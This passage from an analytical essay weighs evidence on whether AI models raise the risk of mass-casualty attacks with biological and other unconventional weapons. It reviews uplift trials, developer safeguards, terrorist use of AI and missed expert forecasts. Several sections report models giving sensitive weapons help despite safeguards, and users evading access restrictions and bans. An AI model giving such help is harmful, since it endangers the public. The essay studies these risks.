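His list also combines obstacles that depend on how hard the work is with obstacles that don't. Better tools could remove the need for patience by shortening the work, even if no one's wishes changed. Fear of infection and a preference for guns should be more likely to persist, because they don't depend on the work's difficulty. Researchers could look at START's 32 abandoned plots to learn which kind of obstacle has mattered more to people who considered an unconventional weapon and gave up.

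Past predictions of easy access were premature, which is another reason for caution. Joy wrote in 2000 that such abuses were already widely within the reach of individuals and small groups, but they weren't. Jefferson and colleagues quote a 2003 article that called the home molecular laboratory "not far off" and a 2008 article that asked readers to imagine a world where almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. Amodei himself says that biological weapons still take an enormous amount of expertise. These failed predictions are evidence that people who know a technology well tend to expect its dangers too soon. They are weaker evidence about AI, because AI is supposed to supply the expertise that earlier tools still required.

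### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the same worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than especially careful technology policy.

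Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real atomic bombs need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have these weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a bomb from a few household objects. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

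Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

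A more destructive attack can be harder to carry out and still make the world count as vulnerable. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that killed billions in the same time, only one team would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that some group would do so within a few years.

He says the existence of willing attackers "almost follows from the law of large numbers". If each person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will include hundreds who do. He adds that the first such attack would put the idea in everyone's mind and make further attacks more likely.

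This argument depends mainly on the word "appreciable". Among eight billion people, a rate of one in ten million gives 800 willing attackers, one in a billion gives eight, and one in a hundred billion most likely gives none. By the law of large numbers, the actual number will be close to the expected number when the expected number is large, but the rate itself has to be estimated from other evidence. Attacks with easily obtained conventional weapons make it hard to believe that as few as one in a hundred billion people would be willing to destroy a city, but they are much weaker evidence about how many want to end civilisation.

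Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for a vulnerable world is also far above the threshold for a mass-casualty attack. A world with several attacks a year that each killed 1,000 people would not be vulnerable in his sense.

Milan Ćirković, whose volcano model introduced the anthropic shadow, writes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn works for philosophical thought experiments but is "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world. Engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones are likely to be and avoid them. He also remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove. That seems right, because a world with no black balls in the urn would have exactly the same history as a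 lucky world with several.

His other point, which bears more directly on motive, is that the size of the apocalyptic residual depends on what societies do to their members. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant fraction of it, and that resisting them would make it smaller. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim, but the general point does not depend on the novel. It also implies that the number of people who want mass death could grow as well as shrink. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a refutation of them.

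Bostrom writes that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance and, for some dangers, real-time worldwide surveillance. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see this as the most dramatic sign yet of what happens when scholars embrace the logic of security uncritically. Their objection to the remedy is serious, since a government with such powers could do enormous harm, but it isn't evidence about whether the world is vulnerable. Bostrom also lists narrower measures against biological risks, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, which give partial protection with far fewer drawbacks.

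### Which evidence expires?

When the means become much easier to get, some of the old evidence loses its value and some of it does not.

| Old evidence | What it is worth after the change |
|---|---|
| Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack | Almost nothing as an estimate of the new yearly rate |
| Extrapolation from small attacks | Little, unless large and small attacks become easier to the same degree |
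| The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda | Little, if the new tools remove what stopped them |
| How seldom people use guns and bombs to kill as many as they can | Most of its value, as evidence of motive |
| How seldom trained biologists attack | Most of its value for trained biologists, less for anyone else |
| Al-Qaeda's secret work on these weapons | All of its value, as proof that some groups have had the motive |
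| The success of police in stopping plots | Some, but less if plots need less time or fewer people |

When the means become easier to get, the evidence that becomes outdated is mostly about how often attacks happen and how difficult they are. For example, the power-law estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* could be sound for the past and still be wrong by a large factor once more people can attack or each attack is more likely to succeed.

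Evidence about motive stays relevant longer than evidence about difficulty, but not indefinitely, because what people want changes with what they think is possible. Some evidence about difficulty may remain useful too. If the hardest part of the work is manual skill or teamwork, a tool that supplies only information doesn't make that part easier. Eden's question about which skills new tools still require therefore matters here as well.

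New evidence would also start to accumulate. In the amateurs' world, where we would expect ten attacks a year after the change, the chance of four months without one would be less than 4 percent, and a quiet year would all but rule that world out. A lower attack rate would take much longer to rule out. Ten quiet years after the change would limit the new rate to about 0.3 attacks a year, and it would take 50 quiet years to return to the old limit of 0.06.

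This assumes that the change is sudden and that people react to it at once. Suppose instead that the amateurs' chances double every two years, starting from one in a million. In the amateurs' world, the expected number of attacks would be only 0.6 in the first ten years, with a better than even chance of none, and about 20 in the next ten. Forecasters who saw nothing unusual in the first decade could easily conclude that the technology had made no difference.

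### Technology that helps the defenders

New technology could also make attacks harder to carry out or less deadly, and the old record would then make the future look more dangerous than it is. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy way to cause destruction and closing when people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost.

Several defences would help whatever the attackers' motives. Kaufman wants systems that detect new diseases early enough to act, better and cheaper protective equipment so essential work can continue during a pandemic, and faster evaluation of vaccines. Amodei adds air purification and new treatments. Because a mass-casualty attack is defined by its deaths, medicine can prevent one even after the attacker has struck, for example by stopping an outbreak at 50 deaths, before it reaches the threshold of 1,000.

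AI companies can also refuse to help. Amodei writes that Anthropic has trained its models to refuse such requests and runs a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers, which accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors could save money by not running such a program, since nothing required them to when he wrote. Police and intelligence agencies can use AI too, for example to search more information than their staff could read.

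In the experts' world, where easier means make no difference, defences that stop nine in ten attacks would cut the expected number from one a century to one every thousand years. In the amateurs' world, the same defences would still leave one attack a year once the means became easier to get. They would have to stop 999 in every 1,000 attacks to return the risk to its original level.

Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage in biology for now, because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then quickly organise vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. He acknowledges that future technology could shift the balance. Timing may matter as much as the eventual balance, because a tool that gives advice can reach millions of people within days of its release, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered.

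## Has AI already changed what attackers can do?

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people without waiting for an attack. They call this help *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of success from using a tool such as an AI model. So far, AI has helped novices a lot with answering questions on a computer and much less with work in a laboratory.

### Models against virologists

The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise got 22.1 percent right, and the leading model got 43.8 percent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and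 colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

The scores are low partly because of strict marking. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Ten statements allow more than 1,000 possible answers, so guessing would score far below 44 percent.

By November 2026, models that anyone can download scored well above the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of these "open-weight" models on the questions that need no images. The best model scored 56.4 percent and the experts 21.1 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 43.8 percent because the company left out 172 of the 279 questions. But the leading model of 2025 scored about twice as high as the experts on its version of the test, and the best open-weight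 model of late 2026 scored about 2.7 times as high.

Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel reports that in June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI publicly warned that certain AI systems were already better than virologists with doctorates at answering questions about very technical laboratory work. Published test scores support this claim. But as Reflection AI points out, the test does not measure whether a model would help someone do harm, whether anyone could carry out the work, or whether a person would do it better with the model than without it.

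### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested the last of these with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, and the others could use only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

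The comparison with experts may favour the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample was also small, and participants knew whether they had AI. But an effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so uplift could grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stop improving.

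*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon model before its release on attack planning, which is a different task from answering questions. The researchers asked 527 people to plan fictional attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Most had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group had only an ordinary search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise. Experts graded the plans without knowing which groups had used the model.

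Before the study, the researchers set a demanding standard for what they called material uplift. The model had to produce a large and statistically clear improvement both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. Of the four kinds of unconventional weapon, it met the standard only for radiological weapons, and the results for biological weapons were the least concerning. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model, and found that it no longer met the standard for any of the four.

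A model can fall short of such a strict standard and still help somewhat. More importantly, nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only guess which would have worked. Their lowest average estimate was that the biological plans made with the model had a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. Even if that is right, it offers limited comfort, because about one in 40 such attempts would succeed.

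RAND ran an early trial of attack planning with the models of summer 2023 and found no statistically significant effect. Models have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of advanced work with viruses.

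Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

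The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress, where AI did seem to help. At 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have had no effect or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but a very large increase is unlikely.

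A gain of 1.4 times on each task would compound if someone had to succeed at several independent tasks in a row. Success at five such tasks would become more than five times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the same analysis put the gain for the whole three-task sequence at only 1.3 times. Real tasks are not independent, because a person who is good at one is probably good at the next.

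The trial partly supports the view that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But one task that the researchers had expected to require a lot of tacit knowledge proved much easier. More than half of the people with only the internet completed it without a teacher.

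### From a test score to a completed attack

Exam questions are already worked out and come with an answer key, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, the models often gave wrong information. Novices with AI made their first choices sooner than those without it, but no more accurately.

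How much a person gains from AI probably depends on their expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but they could test it on only one task, and most of their participants had very similar levels of experience. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the organisation's own biologists tried an OpenAI model and found that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, though people still had to contribute.

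If trained people gain the most from AI, trials of novices understate how much it changes what the groups that worried earlier writers could do, since those groups had money and some technically educated members. AI would also have done more so far to strengthen people who were already fairly capable than to create the danger Amodei fears most, a disturbed loner with a virologist's ability.

Even participants who succeeded in a laboratory trial would have done much less than an attack requires. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory, paid them to attend, and set separate tasks that they did not have to combine into a single project. An attacker would have to find money and a place to work, keep going without a schedule, and avoid the police. About half of the participants were also studying biological sciences, which probably makes them more able than a typical violent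 loner. But an attacker could take much longer than the trial's eight weeks, so the trial may underestimate what some people could do.

The same gap exists for models that design molecules rather than answer questions. In 2022, scientists working for a Swiss government institute got a drug-discovery model to suggest thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a terrorism scholar whom Bergen quotes, pointed out that having a list of chemicals doesn't mean having the chemicals themselves. Drug companies use the same method, and only a few of the millions of compounds they consider are good enough to produce. In August 2026, Stanford scientists went further and made 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. The viruses were not pathogens, and Bergen notes that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

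### Why developers added safeguards

In 2025 the makers of the leading models began to treat help with biological weapons as a present risk. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 partly because the company's trials had found that AI help notably improved plans for acquiring such weapons. In June, OpenAI warned that its next models might help people with little scientific training. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some of those models to reach the "high-risk" level in the company's rules, and the company said it was increasing its safety testing.

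Their assessments have since become more worrying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so the safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it can no longer give that assurance about its newer models.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model still lacked the ability to help make novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published that September, concludes that that version could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also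 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

These statements are informed opinions about what a model could do, and nobody has tested them by completing a weapon. The summary *CB Threat Models* describes Anthropic's trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which people planned a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found no plan that could credibly have been carried out and to which the model had contributed a great deal. This evidence is second-hand and covers only one model, but it is consistent with Amazon's finding that biological plans improved little.

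Developers' decisions to add safeguards are also hard to interpret because a company may have found a danger or only failed to rule one out. Anthropic says it added its strictest safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising, but safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate scientists, so companies have some reason not to add them for show. The decisions are good evidence that people who have examined the models closely think the risk is real, but they don't show how large the risk is.

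They also don't show how much help an attacker can get in practice, since safeguards are imperfect. Almost 90 percent of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. According to Bergen, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction in 2026. It judged that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. These were judgements about the answers, which nobody tried to act on.

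### Would terrorists want to use it?

Some of the strongest doubts about AI uplift come from people who study terrorism rather than AI. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin pointed out in 2026 that terrorists usually prefer technology that is accessible and reliable. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote that July that terrorists "are often capable adopters", though not pioneers in the usual sense. Bergen, who reports both views, gives the example of vehicle attacks, which need little skill or preparation. An Islamic State supporter killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

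On this view, even an AI model that greatly improved someone's chances of succeeding with an unconventional weapon might change nothing, because a gun would still be easier and more certain. This explains the past well but is less reassuring about the future, because a preference for reliable methods protects people only while unconventional weapons remain unreliable. A group that would never invent a method might copy it once someone else had shown that it worked.

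In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni assumes for the sake of argument that an AI model without safeguards gives an angry loner everything in the published research. He still doubts that this person could turn the information into a weapon that caused mass casualties, or could work for as long as that would take without telling anyone. He also asks why such a person would not buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall instead.

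Mauroni also challenges those who worry about organised groups to "name one." Al-Qaeda is a fair answer, since its leaders have said for decades that they want such weapons and it once ran a secret programme. But Mauroni could reply that this shows only what al-Qaeda wants, and that nobody has shown it to be building anything with AI. He thinks intelligence agencies could watch the few groups that might try more easily than governments could regulate AI. He would also rather spend money on natural pandemics, which he considers much more likely and which could affect tens of millions of people.

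His argument is strongest on motive, which no test of a model can measure, and weaker on what models can do. He bases some of his scepticism on stories about poor AI products. His thought experiment assumes that a model only collects what is already in journals, but the exam results suggest that models can also help people solve practical problems. He accepts that a model could help with some of the work, so he disagrees with Anthropic mainly about how hard the rest would be.

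Some critics of the debate want concern redirected rather than reduced. Mauroni discusses an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biological risks at a British think tank. They think AI companies pay too much attention to a "lone wolf" who releases a virus and too little to states, terrorist groups and other kinds of weapon. An attack can kill 1,000 people without involving a contagious disease. Amazon's study also gives their view some support, because a test of biological knowledge alone would have missed the study's one clear warning.

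### Who has used AI so far?

Members of at least one terrorist group have used AI to plan violence. For a July 2026 study that Bergen cites, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of this involved unconventional weapons.

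As Byman and Subrahmanian's description would lead us to expect, the group took up a cheap, easy-to-use tool and applied it to weapons it already knew. It already had the motive to kill, and AI seems to have improved its means. The training sessions may be the most important detail, because they show that groups can teach the skill of using AI, which many of the novices in the trials lacked.

The study is good evidence that terrorists will use AI, but only weak evidence that they will not use it to pursue unconventional weapons. The 27 former Boko Haram members may not have known about a secret project, and some may have left before the models became much good at biology. Even if there was no project, the group may have considered one and thought it too difficult, rather than lacked interest.

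The fullest public account of possible biological misuse is in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons but could also have medical uses. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins. The users had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where its models are available, and in at least four cases the research had links to state institutions or funding. Anthropic banned the accounts, but one operator was back within days.

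Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may need the same information, and a scientist may not know what the work is for. According to the report, the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The people whose motives are easiest to identify may also be the least dangerous, because the report finds that users who openly state a wish to cause harm are often unsophisticated.

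The cases are more informative about means. In one, safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help. In another, a more capable model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. AI is evidently useful to professional scientists in sensitive fields. But these scientists already had training, colleagues and laboratories, so we cannot infer from their experience what a terrorist group without those things could do with AI.

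The five cases are also a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can see only what happens on its own service. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company presents its findings as evidence that such institutions routinely evade its controls, not of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". No case in the report involves a terrorist group or a lone attacker pursuing a biological weapon. Such people may not have tried, may have used other models, or may have gone undetected.

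### What are three quiet years worth?

Bergen's review, which runs to September 2026, reports no mass-casualty attack, with or without AI. By then, capable AI models had been widely available for about three years. If AI changed the yearly risk, those few years are the only direct evidence about the new rate.

The rule of three does not work for a three-year record, because it gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of 3/3, or 100 percent. Solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives the exact limit, about 63 percent. Even a yearly risk of one in two would therefore be compatible with the record, though nobody has other grounds for believing the risk is that high.

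| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 40% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 63% | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

Suppose a forecaster in 2023 saw a 50 percent chance that AI would raise the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack from 1 percent to 10 percent. Three years without one should lower that probability only to 43 percent. If the forecaster had considered an increase from 1 to 2 percent instead, the probability would fall from 50 to just over 49 percent. These three years should therefore change a forecaster's view only slightly, whether or not they were worried at the start.

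The upper limit also depends on the starting date. The first models to outscore most virologists appeared around 2025. If the count starts in the middle of that year, it covers only about a year and a half of evidence, and the upper limit rises to 86 percent.

Preparation also takes time, so a new ability would affect attacks only after a delay. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for about five years. If an attack now takes two years to prepare, anyone who started after the first of the three years would not be ready yet. Only one year would then count as a test, and the upper limit would be 95 percent.

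Safeguards, like police work, make years without an attack harder to interpret. Three such years put an upper limit of about one attack a year on the average rate. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the attacks that AI would otherwise have made possible, the limit without them would be about ten a year, as high as the rate in the amateurs' world once the means become easier to get. If safeguards stopped almost nothing, perhaps because hardly anyone asked for help with such an attack, the limit would stay at about one.

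Three years without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack are evidence against the most extreme claims about AI. If anyone with a chatbot could already have killed thousands of people, with little delay and no effective safeguards, and if thousands of people wanted to, somebody would almost certainly have done it by now. A smaller increase in risk, or one that began only recently, would not show up in the record.

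The conditions of those years are also changing. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it has much less control over an open-weight model, which people can run themselves. When the first models outscored virologists in 2025, their makers could still monitor how people used them. Now that open-weight models also outscore virologists on the same kind of question, even a perfect record under the old safeguards would be weak evidence about what will happen without them.

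## How have forecasts of such attacks fared?

Three years without a mass-casualty attack are little evidence about the risk since AI models became capable. But experts have published dated forecasts of attacks with unconventional weapons since at least 2005, and several of the deadlines have passed. If these forecasts had been accurate, we would have reason to trust experts' judgement where the count of past attacks is uninformative. The best-known forecasts look too high so far, although some were too vague to score, and even the clear misses are weaker evidence than they seem.

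### Eighty-five experts in 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the answers of the 85 who replied. Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world, by a government or terrorists. For biological and chemical weapons he asked about a major terrorist attack that "inflicts numerous fatalities", and for radiological weapons about a dirty bomb that "affects a major portion of a city".

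| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar added that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a review from Johns Hopkins University, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) could not find any combination of the averages or medians that produced those numbers. But if the four risks were independent, the medians would give 48 and 67 percent, or roughly 50 and 70. If Lugar calculated his figures this way, he used a method he had ruled out in the previous sentence because the risks are not independent.

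Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks had happened by the time they wrote. This is indisputable for nuclear explosions, but for chemical weapons it depends on how one reads the question. The chlorine bombings in Iraq killed "numerous" people, but most died from the explosions. The 2013 Damascus attack killed far more, but most investigators blamed a government.

Many of the experts seem to have been guessing. Far more of them gave answers between 50 and 59 percent than answers in the ranges just above or below, presumably because people often write 50 when they have no idea. Booker and colleagues estimated that the kind of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 percent of the variation in the answers.

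Their conclusion that the experts predicted poorly seems too harsh, at least on the evidence they give. They base it partly on the fact that hardly anyone answered zero, but a forecast of 10 percent isn't wrong just because nothing happens. If the four risks are treated as independent, the experts' median ten-year estimates imply about a one in three chance of a decade without any of the attacks, and the mean estimates imply one in five. Neither figure makes a decade without attacks surprising. Such a decade refutes only the four experts who put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100 percent.

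Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it by mid-2023, most of which took the results at face value.

### "More likely than not"

In December 2008, *World at Risk*, a report by the congressionally established Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, called it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The forecast drew attention around the world.

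No mass-casualty attack took place by then, but the commission had set no minimum number of deaths. Henry Sokolski, one of its nine members, criticised the forecast within weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said it depended on a government estimate in which the attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Bob Graham, the chairman, had already noted in December that the anthrax letters cost the government and the economy billions of dollars, though they killed few people.

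The forecast was wrong about mass killing, but on Sokolski's reading it nearly came true. In the spring of 2013 people mailed letters containing a toxin to President Obama, and nobody died. Whether this was terrorism is also debatable, since START classes most such letters as ordinary crime. If chemical weapons count, the forecast could hardly have failed, because START records several small chemical attacks in a typical year. The commission's mandate covered all four kinds of weapon, but its report dealt only with biological and nuclear ones.

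The "unless" clause also makes the forecast hard to judge, because an attack would have vindicated the commission, while the absence of one might mean that the world had acted in time. Nobody defined decisive action beforehand, so nobody can check whether the world took it. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast and described it as unanimous, despite Sokolski's objections.

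Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) later surveyed experts about biological weapons alone in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They wanted to know how likely these weapons were to threaten national security, because the answer affects which kinds of biological research are too dangerous to do or publish. The experts' estimates of the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years averaged somewhat above 50 percent, but covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. The ten years ended in 2025, and neither START's data, which run to 2024, nor Bergen's review of September 2026 includes such an attack.

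### A bet that COVID-19 left undecided

In 2017 the British astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. UnHerd, a British online magazine, gives the stake as $400. Under the terms quoted by Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*, a "bioerror" was an accident with the same effect as an attack, and casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but not indirect deaths.

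The pandemic was easily large enough for Rees to win the bet. *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021), a commentary in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, cited 1.8 million deaths in 2020 and declared Rees the winner. But he wins only if the pandemic began with human error, such as a laboratory accident. Pinker wins if the virus passed from animals to people without such an error, and scientists and governments still disagree about which happened. The bet was still open when Rees (2021) asked in a New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, whether it was time to pick a winner. The science writer Ridley expected Rees to have to pay, but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

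Such cases can be scored without waiting for agreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, included a question about outbreaks that escape from laboratories. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that an outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event if a panel of experts puts the chance that it came from a laboratory at 30 percent. Under that rule, Rees would be partly right, to a degree that could change with new evidence.

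The bet covered accidents as well as attacks, so even an outright win for Rees would not be evidence about terrorism. Neither man stated a probability. If the stakes were equal, the bet suggests only that Rees thought his chance of winning was at least one in two, and people also make public bets to draw attention to a danger.

### What does a missed forecast prove?

In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, looked back at the Lugar survey. There had been no attack in more than four years, so the writer, who admitted to being "lousy at statistics", thought 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be right. This is a common mistake, because if a forecast of 25 percent is accurate, the deadline will pass without an attack three times in four.

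To judge a forecaster, we need another forecaster to compare them with. Suppose one gives a 50 percent chance of an attack in each of several periods, and the other gives 5 percent. The table assumes that the periods are independent and that no attack happens in any of them.

| Quiet periods | Chance if 50% is right | Chance if 5% is right | Evidence in favour of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 |
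| 3 | 12.5% | 86% | 6.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 77% | 25 to 1 |

After one miss, someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally should still give the alarmed one a 34 percent chance of being right. That chance falls to 13 percent after three misses and to 4 percent after five.

The five-year figure from the Lugar survey, the commission's forecast and the 2015 survey all put the chance at about 50 percent or more, and no mass-casualty attack followed any of them. The three-miss row of the table is the wrong way to judge them, though, because their periods and participants overlap. The commission's five years began before Lugar's had ended. Graham Allison, whose work on nuclear terrorism appeared earlier, answered Lugar's questionnaire and sat on the commission. Former senator Sam Nunn answered the questionnaire and testified to the commission.

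The forecasts also assumed that terrorists wanted to use these weapons. Lugar wrote that terrorists would use them "if allowed the opportunity", and the commission wrote that terrorists were determined to attack with such weapons "if they can". Anyone who believes this will treat access to the weapons as the only real obstacle and expect an attack soon after access improves.

Forecasts that share an assumption can all be wrong together. Suppose three forecasters, writing at the same time, each estimate the chance of an attack in a different period. They agree that there is an even chance that many terrorists are eager to use these weapons. If that is true, the chance of an attack is 90 percent in each period, and if it is false, 10 percent. Each forecaster will therefore say 50 percent. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of no attack in any of the periods would be one in eight.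 But all three depend on the same unknown fact, so the chance is 36.5 percent (half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³). Three periods without an attack are therefore not much more surprising than one, which has a 50 percent chance.

The misses are still strong evidence against the assumption that many terrorists are eager. In this example, its probability falls from one in two to about one in 700. A forecaster could reasonably have started at 50 percent, but should have lowered that estimate to 18 percent after the first quiet period. Keeping it at 50 percent would have required a new reason, such as a change in technology.

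The real forecasts count as somewhere between one and three independent misses. They are moderate evidence that the experts of 2005 to 2015 overestimated the danger, probably because those experts thought more groups were eager to use such weapons, or could get them more easily, than was the case. This evidence is too weak to show that experts who worry today are wrong, especially if their reasons are different.

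### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, which brought together 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other before making their final forecasts.

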